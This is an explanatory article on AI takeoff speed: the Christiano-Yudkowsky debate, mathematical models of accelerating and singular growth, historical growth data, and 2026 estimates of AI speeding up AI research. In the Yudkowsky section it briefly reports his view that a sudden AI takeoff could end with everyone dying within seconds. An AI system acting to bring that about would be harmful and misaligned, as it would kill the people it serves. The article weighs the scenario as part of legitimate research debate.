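# AI takeoff speed, productivity growth and the value of long-term work

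## What takeoff speed is and why it matters for long-term work

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a modest influence on the world to a dominant one. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability, or the economic output it drives, rises around the point where AI matches human workers. Researchers on AI risk have argued about it since the 2000s, mainly because a gradual rise would leave time to find and correct dangerous faults. Takeoff speed also affects the value of long-term work. A laboratory that starts a ten-year study, or a utility that builds a dam, pays now for benefits that arrive in the late 2030s, and their value depends on how much the world changes in between.

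### Arrival, speed and jumps

Discussions of takeoff often conflate timelines, speed and continuity, which CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats separately. Timelines are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Speed is how fast things change after that, whether over days or years. Continuity is whether an observer could have extrapolated each stage from the earlier ones, or whether the change comes in jumps.

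In a smooth takeoff, AI capability or growth rises without sudden jumps, so each stage follows one that is only slightly weaker. A discontinuous takeoff contains a sudden jump that departs from earlier trends. Either kind can be fast or slow. If AI capability doubles in a year, then in a month, then in a week, and each system is only a little better than the last, the takeoff is smooth but over in little more than a year. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is too steep to ski down safely.

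Alexander was writing about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, whose report is on the website of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Davidson measures takeoff speed as the time AI takes to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" includes having enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every worker replaced. He estimated that takeoff would take about three years, and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within a year.

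Whether a takeoff of a few years is slow or fast depends on the scale. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. As the research group AI Impacts summarises his scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Many people had called Davidson's few years "slow".

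Definitions of takeoff speed also differ in what they measure. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on Davidson's model, distinguishes the speed at which AI improves from the speed at which its effect on the world grows. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure the effect on the world. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by 2028, and asks how many years of progress in batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, at the old human pace, would then fit into each calendar year. On a fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or less. On a slow view, AI must also automate chip factories and the rest of its own supply chain, so the same change takes years.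 Many sceptics expect no takeoff, only a modest speed-up or a continuation of 2% growth that would otherwise have faded.

Cotra notes that a graph of AI's cognitive abilities could climb smoothly throughout, while people outside the AI companies see technology advance almost in a jump. She also thinks disagreement about takeoff speed now accounts for most of the debate about AI risk, since sceptics and alarmed researchers both often expect some form of human-level AI within ten years.

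### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists describe speed by the growth rate, the percentage by which output rises in a year. The doubling time is easier to picture. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in T years, where

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

The doubling time, T, is 35 years at 2% annual growth and just under 5 years at 15%. The economist Charles Jones writes in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese edition of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, that American output per person has grown very steadily by about 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, output per person doubles a little more than four times in 150 years, rising nearly twentyfold.

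| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 |
| 15% | 5 years | 4.0 |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The higher rows are worth considering. The extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has growth reaching 15% by 2030, and some people at AI companies talk of yearly doublings in the 2030s. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think 4–5% is a far more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

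All the rows describe steady growth, where each doubling takes as long as the last. In an accelerating economy, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the definition of takeoff that researchers quote most often is based on this shortening.

### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's objection

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, proposed a test of takeoff speed that avoids the vague terms "human-level" and "superintelligence". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had taken over the gradualist side of an older argument but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

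Even a "slow" takeoff would involve rapid growth. Output must grow by an average of 19% a year to double in four years; at 3% a year, it would rise by less than 13% over that period. Christiano likened slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster.

He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world and make it grow almost as fast as the better one would. The argument relies on the incentive to invest. If it is profitable to raise some sum to train a system that could take over the world, it would have been profitable six months earlier to raise half as much for a less capable system that could remake whole industries.

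Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for longer than almost anyone, went through the essay line by line in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He mostly accepted that there would be a weaker precursor, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He gave the example of a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 but runs out of control at 1.001, though the two piles look nearly identical. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon, and asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

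He also argued that institutions would limit AI's economic effect. If AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, little changes, because trials and approvals take up nearly all the time. Useful but limited AI would therefore barely show up in economic statistics until some system could bypass the bureaucracy altogether. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year, without a boom, and then everyone to die within seconds.

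In his essay, Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution never selected for the ability to build technology, so that ability could leap as a side effect of something else. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case still proves that a small change to a brain can open a great many fields at once.

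Economic history tends to support Christiano's view. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, meaning times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though output figures for those millennia are rough reconstructions. We also can't tell from past output whether machine intelligence has a threshold like that of a nuclear pile.

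Part of the dispute is arithmetic, which Christiano set out in a later comment on the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then starts when AI output equals human output. If both are 100 on that date, a year later AI output is 300 and human output, growing at 2% a year, is 102, so the total has grown from 200 to 402. Four years before that date, AI output was about 1 and human output about 92, so the total had already more than doubled, from 93 to 200, before the one-year doubling began. Takeoff is therefore slow, but only narrowly. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. Total output has grown by little more than a fifth in the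 four years before that, so takeoff is fast.

Tripling is roughly the dividing line in this simple model. Christiano thought that AI output was growing faster than that when he wrote, but that other forces would push the result back towards slow takeoff. The main one is complementarity, which means that people and AI together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. He had raised his probability of fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of that probability in scenarios close to the dividing line. He gave less than 10% to a jump out of nowhere.

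By November 2026 Christiano expected the change much sooner. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. His reason, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), is that AI is taking over more and more of the work of developing AI. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. If superintelligence came in 2027 and yearly doublings followed soon after, the takeoff would be fast by the test Christiano wrote in 2018, even if each AI system along the way had been only somewhat better than the last.

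### Why a slow takeoff brings change earlier

Christiano also observed that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2036 in two different worlds. In one, output grows at 3% a year until then, and the economy of 2036 is about a third larger than that of 2026, with much the same firms, laboratories and laws. In the other, growth stays at 3% until 2032 and output then doubles in four years. By the time superintelligence arrives, that economy is 2.4 times its 2026 size, and people have spent four years working with AI good enough to cause such a boom.

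The comparison holds the final date fixed, a framing Yudkowsky called disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so they expect its large effects later too. Cotra grants that the two beliefs tend to go together, but they don't have to. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date, because AI helps to build AI throughout, not only near the end. He would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp". Christiano's remark can safely be read as saying that slow takeoff puts more economic change before superintelligence, but the timing of each has to be forecast separately.

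The difference is large for someone with a plan that runs to 2036. In a slow takeoff, they get better tools, pay higher prices for some inputs and have plenty of warning while the project is under way. If Yudkowsky is right, the economy stays familiar until the project suddenly stops mattering.

### Three cases and four questions

Future-oriented work takes effort or money now and brings its benefits years later. One example is a ten-year research programme that begins in 2027 and whose main result is expected in 2037. Another is a physical investment such as a dam or a power line, where most of the money is spent before it opens and it then serves for fifty years. A third is preparation for advanced AI itself, through laws, agreements between governments, and methods for keeping AI systems under control.

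Better tools may overtake long-term work. If a team starts a ten-year research project in 2027, a rival who starts the same research in 2034 with much stronger AI might finish in 2035, two years before the first team. At the last century's pace of progress, this was a minor worry for most fields. The risk is smaller for a study that must wait for its subjects to grow old, since no tool shortens the wait. Cheaper power may also undercut a dam in 2045, but by then the dam will have sold electricity for years.

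Early work loses little of its value when it is overtaken if others have already used its results. Data, trained people and half-finished theories all contribute to later research, whether people or machines carry it out. How much they would help a very capable AI is uncertain. The AI might save months by starting from a good human theory, or it might rederive the theory in an afternoon and need only the measurements.

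The value of a project's payoff depends partly on how rich people are when it arrives. After ten years of 15% growth, the average person would have about four times today's income if the gains were widely shared, and an extra thousand dollars would matter less to them than it does now. This reduces the value of any project whose only benefit is more income. The reduction is smaller for a medical finding, because people care at least as much about staying alive as they get richer. A power line may even become more valuable if a larger economy has more use for it.

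Much of the preparation for rapid AI progress is useless if it is finished late, whereas a late opening for the dam only means lost revenue. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that aligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence that reliably does what people intend, could solve some of the problems that rapid AI progress creates, but that other problems will arrive before it does. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power after superintelligence arrives, also have to be in place beforehand. A deadline of this kind can reverse the effect of takeoff speed. The prospect of much better tools in 2034 is a reason to put off some research, but it is also a reason to start the preparation now. If Yudkowsky is right about growth, people won't have an economic boom to warn them that the deadline is near.

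## The mathematics of steps and accelerating growth

Most models of accelerating growth start from one short equation, which relates the speed at which something improves to the level it has already reached:

dA/dt = k A^r

Here A is any quantity that helps produce more of itself, such as the efficiency of AI software or the output of the world economy. The left side is how fast A is rising, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r is an elasticity, meaning that a 1% increase in A makes it rise about r% faster.

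Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). If r is below 1, that rate falls as A gets larger. For example, A rises in a straight line when r is 0, and roughly with the square of time when r is ½. If r is 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the rate keeps rising and growth is super-exponential. A then follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

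These paths can stay close together for a long time. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year at first. After 40 years it reaches 1.8 with r = 0, 2.2 with r = 1, and 5 with r = 2. After 50 years it is 2.0 with r = 0 and 2.7 with r = 1, but infinite with r = 2. When r = 2, the first doubling takes 25 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

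Steady exponential growth therefore needs r to be exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge condition. Horii (2023) objects in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that existing theories typically need spillovers of one exact strength to produce long-term growth, and that micro-level observations don't confirm any such value.

Diminishing returns don't by themselves keep r below 1. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model of research in which

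dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where A is technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, progress is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, and A is the efficiency with which it uses computing power, then the labour supply is L = CA, where C is the amount of computing power. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows, putting this into Jones's equation gives an exponent on A of 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is only 0.5 for a fixed human staff but 1.2 for AI researchers whose numbers grow with their own efficiency. Whether real AI research has such values is an empirical question.

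### When growth reaches infinity

Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Researchers expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, just as an exponential stops matching an animal population that runs out of food. Until that point, the equation can still describe A's growth well, possibly over many orders of magnitude.

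Ord asks whether growth faster than exponential must always head for infinity at a finite date, which he calls singular growth. The power law makes it look that way, because any r above 1 produces both. He replaces the power with an unspecified function, so that dA/dt = f(A), and works out how long the climb takes. Getting from A to a slightly higher level takes a time equal to the distance divided by the speed, dA/f(A). Adding up all these small times gives the date of the singularity:

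t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity

If dA/dt = f(A) and f(A) stays positive, the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity. If that integral is finite, growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in finite time. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral is 1, so A reaches infinity after one unit of time. For f(A) = A, starting from 1, the integral up to A is log A, which increases without limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time.

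When f(A) = A log A, growth is super-exponential because f(A) grows faster than A. But A stays finite at every date, because the integral of 1/f(A) is log(log A), which has no upper limit, although it rises extremely slowly. The solution is doubly exponential, with A equal to its starting level raised to the power e^t. From a start of 2.7, A reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three. If the logarithm is squared, so that f(A) = A(log A)², A becomes infinite after one unit of time from the same start.

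Ord suggests how A log A might arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of colleagues to learn from, their total contribution is A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same form, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But even a small change in how hard ideas are to find would produce a different form. Ord says the A log A case would matter little if feedback were really continuous.

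### Generation time

In a differential equation model, every improvement starts to help with the next one immediately. In practice, a company must design and train a model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time one cycle of this loop takes the generation time, by analogy with epidemics, where it is the average time between one infection and those it causes. AI has several loops running at once. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, developing a better way to train the next model takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing technology may take decades.

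If the generation time is fixed, singular growth is impossible. Take f(A) = A² again, but suppose the improvement arrives once a year. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. The continuous version would have reached infinity after one year. The yearly version also grows very fast, but A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of loops have finished by then and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the loops get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

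Ord's theorem sets out exactly what singular growth needs when progress comes in steps. Let T_n be the length of the nth loop and ΔA_n the gain it brings. A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if,

- the loop times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grow without limit.

The first condition lets infinitely many loops finish before some date. The second ensures that those loops raise A past every level. If the loops shrink too slowly, A stays finite at every date, however much each loop adds. For example, if the loops last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length has no upper limit, although it takes more than 12,000 of them to fill ten years. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the loops together take about 101 years, and A reaches infinity by then even if the nth loop adds only 1/n.

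The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes half a year. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

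After ten doublings the computers are about a thousand times as fast, and a day and a half remains until year 4. After twenty they are a million times as fast, with two minutes left.

Nobody can design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes. Ord adds that each past doubling took more labour and capital than the last, which Solomonoff's example leaves out. But a minimum generation time would only stop growth from accelerating, not return it to a normal rate. If a doubling can never take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. Shortly before the four-year mark, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed multiplies about 4,000-fold a year.

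Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might go through similar phases. Progress would begin as an exponential at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened the loops, settle into a much steeper exponential once the loops could get no shorter, and level off as the systems approached some limit. Super-exponential growth without a singularity would then be the normal case, rather than the curiosity it is in the continuous equations. For someone planning a ten-year project, the shape of the curve matters less than it may seem. Ord points out that even if AI only sped up research by a constant factor of ten, leaving the shape unchanged, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

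Generation time is easily confused with doubling time. In the yearly example above, A multiplies by 7 in its third year and by 43 in its fourth, so its doubling time falls from about four months to about two. The generation time is still one year, and no singularity follows. Ord also gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. In many economic models, this would be the start of a hyperbola. But if the pattern continued, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Ord therefore suggests that governments require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

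Both of Ord's conditions depend on the whole future path, so even good measurements of a few years of rising or falling returns can't prove whether growth will become singular. The choice of measure also matters. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks that an AI system can complete. That length could in principle go to infinity once the system stopped making mistakes on a fairly narrow set of computer tasks, even though the system might still be worse than people at learning something new.

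### Accelerating growth in history

The power law also fits a good deal of human history. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 2,000 years of population estimates and projected that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that they evidently chose the day as a joke. The forecast was already failing by 2020, when world population growth had fallen to half its 1968 peak of 2.1% a year.

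Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered an explanation for the earlier acceleration. A larger population has more ideas, and any number of people can use an idea at once, so its technology should improve faster. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making them richer. These two assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which means r = 2. Kremer found support for this in population estimates going back to one million BC. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with larger populations later had faster growth in both technology and population.

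The economic historian Brad De Long summarises Kremer's world population figures in a paper on the Equitable Growth site: 4 million in 10,000 BC, 50 million in 1000 BC, 425 million in 1500, 720 million in 1750, 1.2 billion in 1850 and 2.5 billion in 1950. On these figures, population grew by an average of about 0.03% a year over the first nine thousand years, 0.2% between 1500 and 1750, and 0.7% between 1850 and 1950.

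David Roodman, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, uses a small example to show why the same feedback should apply to output. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, which takes each input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. Another generation takes each input to 42. The inputs follow the same sequence as the yearly loop above, and for the same reason they never become infinite. Roodman himself notes that real innovations take time to spread, and that delays prevent infinities.

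Roodman then fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55. This means r is 1.55, and each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Starting from 2019, modelled output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years. The simple curve through the same data puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037. Reaching that level from 2019 would take average growth of 11% a year, compared with less than 4% over the previous 19 years, when output doubled.

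Roodman argues that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth, but he doesn't offer 2047 as a forecast. Standard models produce a constant growth rate only because economists assume that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If output can feed back into every input, the models almost always explode or collapse.

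His tests also show where the model fails. He refitted it to the data available before each date and checked how well it predicted the next figure. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and all four figures since 1990 were low in the predicted range. If growth followed the model, the misses would be scattered randomly. The nineteenth century looks more like a break with the past, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

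### A smooth curve or a few steps

Breaks of this kind fit the account in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which instead divides the same history into periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial economy is moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Each change is a growth-rate step, a lasting jump in the rate of growth, though the industrial one was gradual. This version had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, but it had more adjustable parameters.

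Hanson estimates that if growth sped up again by the same factor as before, output would double about every two weeks, and he expected such a change within about a century. In a newer version of the paper, he gives a doubling time of days and calls the evidence, which rests on two or three past transitions, weak. Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. His preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. The prediction was too low because the model placed the industrial mode's takeover about forty years later than the full data suggest. He concludes that his estimates of timing are less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

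Both descriptions depend on very poor data. Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, and they seemed to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He found almost no evidence that the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend. A single transition fits the data at least as well, and he thinks we are mostly ignorant about growth before modern times.

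In a reply under the essay, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the starting population would erase the apparent acceleration. But he thought discarding them barely changed how likely it was that growth had followed a smooth curve rather than a few steps. A model with three separate exponentials has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. And growth has clearly sped up since 1500, the only period for which Garfinkel trusts the data.

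Roodman said in a comment on Garfinkel's essay that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth is proportional to size. A much weaker link between the two also leads to a singularity, as long as r is above 1. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but noted that Hanson's steps also lead to infinity if they continue. Suppose each mode lasts for eight doublings and is a hundred times faster than the one before. If the present mode doubles output every 15 years, it lasts 120 years, the next lasts 14 months and the one after that lasts four days. The lengths of all the modes add up to about 121 years, which meets Ord's condition on loop times.

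Later work gives some support to the idea of steps. *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) used population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that growth was at first exponential, then gradually sped up, and followed a hyperbola only from about 1700. An earlier abstract by Yakovenko links the change to the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels. On this account, the hyperbola describes only a few centuries of history, which weakens the case for treating it as a law of human development.

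Productivity statistics show even less sign of acceleration. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by roughly equal amounts each year, whatever its level. In the equation at the start this means r = 0, so the percentage growth rate falls as productivity rises. The yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so his long-run picture is a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found the same pattern across countries and periods, and showed that professional forecasts fit additive growth better than exponential growth.

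Roodman's and Philippon's results are partly compatible because they measure different things. Before 1800, most growth in world output was population growth, which productivity leaves out. This also suggests why the acceleration stopped. In the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu argues that the feedback worked only as long as extra output supported extra people. Once richer families began to have fewer children, more output no longer meant more people to have ideas, and growth in the leading economies settled at a few per cent a year. If he is right, the old curve can't be used to date a future explosion. Growth could accelerate again if output could buy more researchers in some other form, which AI might make possible.

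### Five growth paths

The table compares five simple paths over 30 years. It uses continuous compounding, so growth at rate g for t years multiplies output by e^(gt). The figures are therefore slightly higher than yearly compounding would give.

| Path | Output at year 10 (today = 1) | Output at year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Growth rises evenly from 2% to 15% over ten years, then stays at 15% | 2.3 | 47 |
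| Growth of 2% until year 10, then 15% | 1.2 | 25 |
| Growth of 2%, with a one-off doubling of output at year 10 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Hyperbola: growth of 2% divided by (1 − t/40) | 1.3 | 3.0 |

The one-off doubling is a level step. Just after it happens, this economy is the largest of the five, but it still grows at 2%. If growth instead jumps to 15% at year 10, output catches up a little over five years later and is seven times as large by year 30. A sudden leap in what AI can do might produce either path, depending on whether it brings a single round of savings or keeps speeding up further improvements.

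Output at year 30 is nearly twice as high when growth speeds up smoothly over the first decade as when it jumps at year 10. The smooth path averages 8.5% growth over that decade, and the sudden one only 2%. Both economies grow at 15% from then on, so the percentage gap in output never closes. The advantage comes entirely from the earlier start, since a sudden jump at year 5 would lead to the same output at year 30 as the smooth path.

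People can see the change coming only on the smooth path, where growth has already reached 8.5% after five years. At that point, the economy that will jump at year 10 is still growing at 2%.

The hyperbola has the lowest output at year 30 apart from steady growth, yet in the model its output becomes infinite at year 40. Its r is 2.25, well above 1, but its growth rate is only 2.7% at year 10 and 4% at year 20. Growth averages 2.8% over the first 20 years, which would be hard to distinguish statistically from an ordinary run of good years. It then reaches 8% at year 30, 16% at year 35 and 80% at year 39. Someone who started a thirty-year project in year 0 would see little sign of anything unusual for the first 20 years, and would finish it when the growth rate was about to double within five years.

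## The feedback loop from AI to AI research

When Ord applied Jones's equation to AI, he assumed that AI did all the research. In late 2026, people and AI share the work, so whether AI progress speeds itself up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one.

Better AI makes a company's researchers more productive. Their research improves algorithmic efficiency, so training a model of a given ability takes less computing power. The company can then train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model helps with the next round of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because this loop is much quicker than any that depends on making better chips.

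AI companies have published most about the first step. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's coding agents (AI programs that write and run code on their own) worked fewer total hours than its research staff until June 2026. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. These figures measure activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less because research has many other bottlenecks.

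### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the loop must be for what it calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

Suppose all those inputs are fixed and algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1%. The pace of improvement, dA/dt, then changes for two reasons.

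- Past discoveries make the next one easier or harder to find. This effect changes the pace by a%.
- The company's AI becomes c% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the pace by b%. This effect adds b × c%.

The pace therefore changes by a + bc per cent. The percentage growth rate of A is the pace divided by A, and A is now 1% larger, so the growth rate rises only if

a + bc > 1

The sum on the left is the exponent r from the general growth equation. For example, if a is 0.5 and bc is 0.4, the sum is 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency lowers its growth rate by about 7%. If AI becomes more useful in research and bc rises to 0.6, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%.

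The first term, a, would be 1 if a fixed staff could improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, so they have needed more and more researchers to sustain the same growth. Studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that past discoveries alone don't meet the condition, so it can hold only if the second term, bc, makes up the difference.

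Full automation of AI research therefore isn't enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an "intelligence explosion". In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, diminishing returns could still slow progress even with such a machine. AI progress can also speed up for a time while a + bc is below 1, because companies keep adding chips and staff.

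### How strong the loop is now

Nobody has measured b directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The loop is then self-sustaining if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × c > 1

The return to research is λ/(1 − a), where λ is the percentage by which 1% more effort speeds up discovery. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, extra effort only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The return then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

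They estimate c using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many AI benchmarks on one scale. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so each additional point multiplies capability by about 2.7. In past data, 1% more training compute was associated with 6.5% more capability, and they assume that 1% more efficiency has the same effect. Tripling efficiency would therefore add about seven points to the index.

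With these values, the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability must be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released its coding agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

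Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from engineers' estimates of their own work. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up in engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times later. If the speed-up over the same 16 points were 1.6 times, the gain would be only 3% a point. Labour is also only one input to research, so a gain in engineers' productivity overstates the gain in total effort.

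However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

The threshold is itself uncertain, mostly because of the return to research. The table keeps c at 6.5 and varies the two growth rates.

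| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 0.5 | 32% |

The second row uses the highest recent estimate of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which would put the threshold below 9%. The third row is hypothetical, but effort may well have started to grow faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth didn't speed up to match, the return to research has fallen.

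Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, which would lower the threshold to between 13% and 8%. They also calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI took over all AI research, the return stayed in that range, and there were no other bottlenecks.

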